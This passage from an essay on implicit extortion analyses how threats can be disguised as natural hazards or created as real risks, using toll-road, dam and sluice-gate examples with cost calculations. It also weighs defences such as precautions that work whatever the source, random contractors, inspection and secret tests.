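The target can't protect itself by ignoring regularities it can't explain, because much useful knowledge is of this kind and an agent would do badly without it. An organisation is therefore exposed to disguised threats whenever it drops a practice because it "has always worked out poorly in the past" and nobody knows why. People have some protection, since they get angry and look for someone to blame, but this helps only if they suspect that someone caused the harm.

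The method costs the manipulator less when the target gives rare disasters heavy weight. If the target uses expected value, the manipulator has to punish two refusals in three for the average damage to reach $100, at a cost to him of about $333 per refusal. If the target multiplies small probabilities by ten, he needs to punish only one refusal in fifteen, at a cost of about $33 per refusal. Rarer punishments are also harder to recognise as a pattern.

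### The boulder problem

Suppose an agent refuses every threat it recognises but still protects itself from natural hazards, for example by swerving when a boulder rolls towards its car. Anyone who wants something from this agent then has a reason to make their threats look like natural hazards.

The owner of a toll road, for example, could push boulders onto the free road beside it. He asks for nothing, and the drivers never see him. Drivers who would never pay a man to stop throwing rocks will pay the toll if they think the rocks fall naturally. A company does something milder when it has complaints handled by a clerk who can't change the terms. The customer's stubbornness would matter to the company, but the clerk can't act on it.

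One reply is to ask what set the boulder rolling, as with people who turn themselves into sadists. If the toll-road owner pushed it because he expected drivers to swerve, it is his threat. If rain loosened it, the driver should get out of the way. This seems right, but the driver has only about two seconds to react, and a pushed boulder looks the same as one loosened by rain.

An agent could also ignore what the other party is made of and yield at random, as in the game of Chicken, with a probability that depends on the other party's payoffs. But it would then drive straight into a natural boulder, because a boulder has no payoffs and the agent is supposed to refuse to yield when it doesn't know them.

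Any rule gives bad results when the person using it is deceived, so a defender of refusal might call this a problem of information, not of decision theory. But refusing open threats is what makes this deception profitable. Attackers would have no reason to disguise a threat as a natural hazard if the agent paid just as readily when threatened openly. Refusal still deters some attackers, because faking a landslide is harder than writing a letter, and some people who would send a threat to a council that pays won't go to that trouble.

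A single driver, like the railway passenger on the hard bench, has no reputation with the owner, so he should swerve and then call the police. The highway authority decides for thousands of drivers, so its response affects the owner. It can put up a fence, close the toll road whenever rocks fall on the free one, or send someone up the hill to look.

### Threats that leave something to chance

The toll-road owner fakes a natural hazard, but a threatener can also create a real one. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), described threats whose outcome the threatener doesn't fully control. If a country threatens to start a nuclear war over a small dispute, its opponent may not believe it, because the war would destroy the threatening country too. But that country can still send troops into a confrontation that might escalate, and let its opponent worry about the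 risk.

Suppose the upstream town stops repairing its dam until the council pays. A break would do $1 billion of damage to the council's town and $20 million to the upstream town. The upstream town would never break the dam on purpose, but if neglect creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a break each year, its own expected cost is only $20,000 a year. It could extract up to $1 million a year from a council that uses expected value, and up to $10 million from one that weights floods at ten times their probability.

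If the dam breaks, investigators will find corroded bolts and no sign of intent, because nobody intended the break. The council therefore has to ask why the upstream town neglected the dam. If the town can't afford the repairs, and would leave them undone however the council responded, the risk is a hazard, and helping to pay for the repairs may be a bargain. If the town stopped the repairs to frighten the council, the risk is a threat, even if the dam then breaks by accident.

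The upstream town can also increase the threat gradually, for example by letting the water rise a little each week. Both towns then face a growing risk, and the one that gives rare disasters more weight will usually give in first.

### When the council can't tell

Suppose the sluice gates develop one genuine fault a year, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the $1 billion flood. A repair costs $50,000. Dishonest contractors can cause similar faults, which the council can't tell from genuine ones, and then collect the repair fee. For simplicity, assume that repairs always work and that the contractors would stop if the council never paid to repair doubtful faults.

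The council can make two mistakes. It can ignore a genuine fault, which costs the weighted loss from the flood minus the $50,000 it saves. Or it can pay a contractor who caused the fault, which wastes $50,000.

| Weight on the flood | Cost of ignoring a genuine fault | Cost of paying one dishonest contractor | Faked faults the council will tolerate for each genuine one |
|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | $50,000 | $50,000 | 1 |
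| 10 × *p* | $950,000 | $50,000 | 19 |
| 100 × *p* | $9.95 million | $50,000 | 199 |

The more weight an agent gives rare disasters, the more sensible it is to treat every doubtful case as a hazard, but this also makes the council easy to exploit. If it weights a disaster at ten times its probability *p*, it will keep paying until 19 faults in 20 are fakes. By then it spends $1 million a year to remove a genuine danger whose expected loss is $100,000. If one more contractor starts faking faults, the council should stop paying. The fakes should then disappear, and the council will want to pay for the genuine fault again. Under maximin it never stops paying, because any fault might be genuine.

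In Shan and Zhuang's model, it was usually safer for the government to err by assuming an intelligent opponent. Here a cautious council finds it safer to assume that there is no opponent, because wrongly suspecting a contractor would leave a faulty gate in place above the town. A government that wrongly assumes an adaptive attacker spends some of its money in the wrong cities.

Officials will also notice much more easily when they have ignored a genuine fault than when they have paid a dishonest contractor. Ignoring the fault may lead to a flood and a public inquiry, but if they pay the contractor, the gate holds and everyone thinks the repair was worth it. A council that learns only from its disasters will therefore become more and more willing to pay.

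### Precautions that work whatever the source

The council can avoid some of this by spending on precautions that work no matter who or what causes the flood. In the example of the two districts, suppose it could buy mobile pumps that cut the damage by 3 for each unit of money, wherever the water comes in. If it spent ten units, a flood would do 70 units of damage in the harbour or 50 in the old town. The expected loss from the river would be 22, and a saboteur could do 70.

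The pumps are less efficient than fixed defences in either district, but they come close to the best result against the saboteur and against the river. They do better than spending everything on the old town if the chance of an attack is above 10%, and better than the spread allocation at any probability. They would be less useful if both districts flooded at once.

Brown and Cox recommend shifting money from predicting where attacks will come to building systems that keep working or recover quickly, which also helps after accidents and storms. Like the embankment round the town centre, these precautions also leave attackers with less to threaten. But Zhuang and Bier warn that the "all-hazards" approach, which looks for protections that work against every kind of emergency, tends to favour emergency response over prevention and doesn't explicitly consider how attackers will react. For example,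 a saboteur who sees that the town has pumps may attack the pump house first.

The council can also buy its protection from someone who couldn't have caused the danger. A dishonest contractor profits from a broken gate only if he gets the job, so the council could give each repair to a firm drawn at random from a long list, or keep its own engineers. It could then stay cautious and repair every fault of uncertain cause without rewarding whoever broke the gate. With the dam, it could pay engineers directly instead of giving the money to the upstream town, although this still saves the town the cost of repairs. The method fails when the manipulator wants something only the council can do, such as dropping a plan for a canal.

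### Finding out who is behind it

Inspecting the faults reduces the doubt about which are genuine. Suppose an inspector costs $5,000 a fault, catches 90% of the fakes, and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine faults. With 19 fakes and one genuine fault a year, the council would spend $100,000 on inspections, $95,000 on the fakes that get through, and an average of $47,500 on the genuine repair. The 5% chance of leaving the genuine fault in place adds $50,000 if the council weights floods at ten times their probability. The total is about $290,000, compared with $1 million for paying everyone. The saving would probably grow, because contractors who expect to be caught have less reason to break gates.

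The inspector doesn't help a council that uses maximin. As long as he might be wrong, the worst case after he rejects a fault is still a flood, so the council will pay for the repair anyway. Investigation is useful only to an agent that gives a disaster less weight when evidence makes it less likely.

The council could also use the fact that a manipulator reacts to what he sees. Poor work by the replacement firm will make a gate fail regardless of who is thought to have done it, while an old contractor who is jamming the gate will do so when he believes he has lost the job. The council could secretly have the replacement firm do the maintenance while the old contractor's name stays on the public contract, or announce a change of firm that it hasn't made. Failures that depend on which firm is announced, rather than which firm does the work, would be strong evidence of sabotage. Similarly,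 a company that fears a rival's smear campaigns could try a change on a few customers whom the rival isn't watching.

*Implicit extortion* offers no general remedy, but it recommends considering who might want to manipulate the target, what they would gain, and what power they have. One reader added that, besides paying or waiting to be harmed, a target can negotiate, move away or try to deter the attacker.

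Secret tests work best on small harms that happen often. If a gate jams several times a year, the council will have an answer within a few years. A fault with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a flood each year could go untested for many lifetimes. For dangers that rare, the council has to rely on physical evidence, such as tool marks on a bolt, and on knowing who was near the gate.
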